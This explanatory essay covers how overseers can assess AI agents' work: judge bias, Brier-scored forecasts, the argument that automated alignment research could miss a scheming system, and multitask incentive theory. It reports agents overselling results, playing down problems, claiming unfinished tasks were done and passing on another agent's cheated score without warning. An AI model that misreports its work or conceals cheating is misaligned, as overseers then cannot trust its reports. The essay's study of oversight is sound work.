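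Hong's tasks come from a single organization, whose own people decided which work was better. Other evidence on self-preference is mixed. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, which found that more capable models were no less biased toward their own work and could be more biased. Garg (2026) found in *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?* that judges favored stories from their own model family only slightly. An overseer can measure a particular judge's bias by having it compare AI and human work that experts have already ranked, without telling it which is which.

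### Forecasts scored later

Some judgments imply a prediction that time will test. The owner could ask the agent for the probability that at least eight of the nine oolong buyers will order again within three months, and record the answer before dropping the tea. The usual measure for one such forecast is the Brier score:

(f − o)²

Here f is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.8 scores 0.04 if the customers return and 0.64 if they don't, while a forecast of 0.5 scores 0.25 either way. The score gives the agent a reason to report its real confidence, because exaggeration and excessive caution both raise its average score over many forecasts.

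The owner needs dozens of scored forecasts on similar questions to learn how far to trust the next one. A single score is too little to go on, since even a good forecast of 0.8 will fail one time in five. Even over ten forecasts, a forecaster whose 80 percent predictions come true 80 percent of the time will get six or fewer right about 12 percent of the time.

The forecast also has to test the judgment that matters. If all nine customers return, dropping the oolong probably did little harm, but the owner still won't know whether they would have spent more if the tea had stayed. To find out, the owner could hide the tea from a random half of the website's visitors for three months and compare what the two halves spend. If the tea is rarely bought, though, the effect may be too small to detect.

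Testing forecasts on past events is quicker but brings back the problem that models may remember the outcomes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* found signs of this for some of its questions, though the models' errors were about as correlated without those questions.

Delayed scoring works only if the overseer can safely wait. A shop can survive a bad decision about one tea and learn from it, but for some assessments of AI systems, waiting to find out whether they were wrong could be disastrous.

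### The argument about automated alignment research

Alignment research tries to make AI systems do what people intend, and a leading proposal for coping with more powerful systems is to have AI agents do more and more of it. Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, published an argument in May 2026 that this could lead developers to release a dangerous system in the belief that it was safe. The argument doesn't require any agent to sabotage the research. It has six steps:

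1. The research must produce an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next AI system is scheming, which means covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. The estimate has to be accurate as well as low.
2. Reaching that estimate involves fuzzy tasks, which have no clear criteria for success, and people's judgment on some of them is systematically flawed. Nobody can safely put a powerful system where it could do serious harm just to see what it does. Researchers have to study substitutes, such as tests of honesty, and judge what the results imply.
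3. Agents trained on flawed human judgments will make errors that human reviewers also tend to miss.
4. Errors in AI research will be harder to find than errors in human research. Training for approval favors mistakes that reviewers don't notice. Agents also make unfamiliar kinds of mistakes, resemble one another and produce more work than people can check carefully. Eventually they may rely on arguments that no person can follow.
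5. Other fields correct their errors by trying ideas and seeing which fail. In this case, a false assessment could lead to the release of a dangerous system before anyone finds the error.
6. Agents must therefore do these tasks reliably the first time, and nobody yet knows how to train them to.

The assessment can be wrong even if every study behind it is sound. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give evidence that a system isn't scheming but share an assumption nobody has questioned. To use invented numbers, suppose the starting probability of scheming is 20 percent, an honest system always passes a study, and a scheming one passes each study 30 percent of the time. If the studies are independent, a scheming system passes all ten with probability 0.3¹⁰, and ten passes lower the probability of scheming to about one in 680,000. Now suppose there is a 10 percent chance that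 the shared assumption is false, in which case a scheming system passes every study. Ten passes then lower the probability only to about one in 41, and ten more studies with the same assumption would barely change it.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) reply to Bowkis and colleagues that agents can work on the parts of alignment that researchers can measure. They had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 look for training methods that reduce ten known failures, such as deception and flattery of users, and used public benchmarks to judge whether a method worked. The best methods also worked on larger models and on a benchmark the agents hadn't optimized for. These methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each.

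That result is strong evidence that agents can do useful alignment research when there is a good measure of success. It narrows the argument to work that has no trusted measure, but doesn't refute it, because somebody still has to judge whether a lower deception score means that a more powerful system will be honest. The extra benchmark makes that inference safer, but it is also a proxy for the honesty researchers care about.

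Human researchers also make errors and share biases, as Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge, so their case depends on AI errors being harder to find. The forecasting and multiple-choice results support the claim that models share errors, and the forecasting study found that they do so much more than people typically do. But when Bertran and colleagues had agents analyze identical datasets, the agents often contradicted one another, which would alert a reviewer. None of these experiments involved alignment research, and Bowkis and colleagues offer mainly arguments, not measurements, that AI errors in that field will be harder for people to spot.

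The claim that trial and error won't work can be challenged in a similar way, since developers do find and correct failures in current systems, often before serious harm occurs. Bowkis and colleagues accept that misalignment in current models is often easy to catch, but warn that methods tested on weaker systems may fail on systems more capable than people. How much this warning matters depends on whether milder failures of the same kind would come before dangerous ones, which nobody can settle from today's systems alone. Bowkis and colleagues show that a convincing assessment could be badly wrong, but they don't estimate how likely this is.

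Greenblatt's essay describes how AI agents can produce misleading research without sabotaging it. Working mostly with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, Greenblatt found that they often oversold their work, played down problems and stopped early while claiming to have finished. This was worst on large or difficult tasks whose results no program could easily check. In one case, an agent merged several other agents' approaches to the same problem without warning that one had got its high score by cheating, though it said so immediately when asked. Greenblatt hadn't seen these models tell a direct, obviously intentional lie, and suspects that training rewarded them for appearing to succeed.

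These observations fit the claim that errors concentrate where reviewers are least likely to notice them, but they are one person's experience with models that newer ones have since replaced. Greenblatt stresses that the tasks were unusually hard and that agents often ran unsupervised for long periods, which probably made the problems more common. The essay gives about a 70 percent chance that within a year these specific problems will be greatly reduced on tasks equally demanding for the models of that time, and about a 45 percent chance that they will be almost eliminated. Greenblatt expects similar problems to persist on work that is very hard to check.

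### When demanding evidence makes the judgments worse

It can backfire if an overseer responds to all this by asking for more evidence about everything that can be checked. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained why in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). They studied a worker whose job has several parts, only some of which the employer can measure. Rewarding the measured parts can draw effort away from the rest. If teachers' pay depends on test scores, for example, they may spend less time encouraging curiosity, which the tests don't measure.

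A simplified version of their model shows why. Let m be the worker's effort on the measured part and u the effort on the unmeasured part. Pay is

w = b + αm

where b is a fixed salary and α is the reward for each unit of measured effort. Suppose that how tiring the job is depends only on the total, m + u. Moving an hour from the unmeasured part to the measured part then raises pay by α and costs the worker nothing. Any reward above zero gives the worker a reason to move every hour. With a fixed salary, a worker who takes some satisfaction in the job has no financial reason to neglect either part. An employer who needs both may therefore do better not to reward the measured part at all.

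Training rewards some of an AI agent's behavior over other behavior, and a job usually limits how many turns the agent can take. Suppose the agent assessing the chatbot has 100 turns for its report, and the company requires evidence for the 32 checkable claims. If each claim takes two turns, the agent has 36 left for the eight judgments. If each takes three, it has only four left. The report would then look better documented, but the agent would have given almost no thought to the judgments on which the release depends.

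Greenblatt had a similar problem with a checklist meant to stop agents from leaving work unfinished. Claude Opus 4.6 spent so long on a very thorough version that its overall performance seemed to get worse. Without a thorough one, it often skipped parts of the task. Greenblatt settled on a shorter checklist and had separate agents do further checks.

Requiring more evidence doesn't always lead agents to fix fewer bugs. Xu and Wu had software outside the agent replay tests, which improved the evidence without reducing the share of bugs that agents fixed.

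The overseer can apply the same idea elsewhere by having the harness save traces, versions and raw inputs automatically. Holmström and Milgrom also recommended grouping tasks by how easy they are to measure, so that rewards for one kind don't distort the other. For the chatbot report, the company could have a program recompute the ten results and have one agent assemble the records for the 22 claims about what was done. A different agent, with its own allowance of turns, would write the eight judgments, and a person would read them in full.
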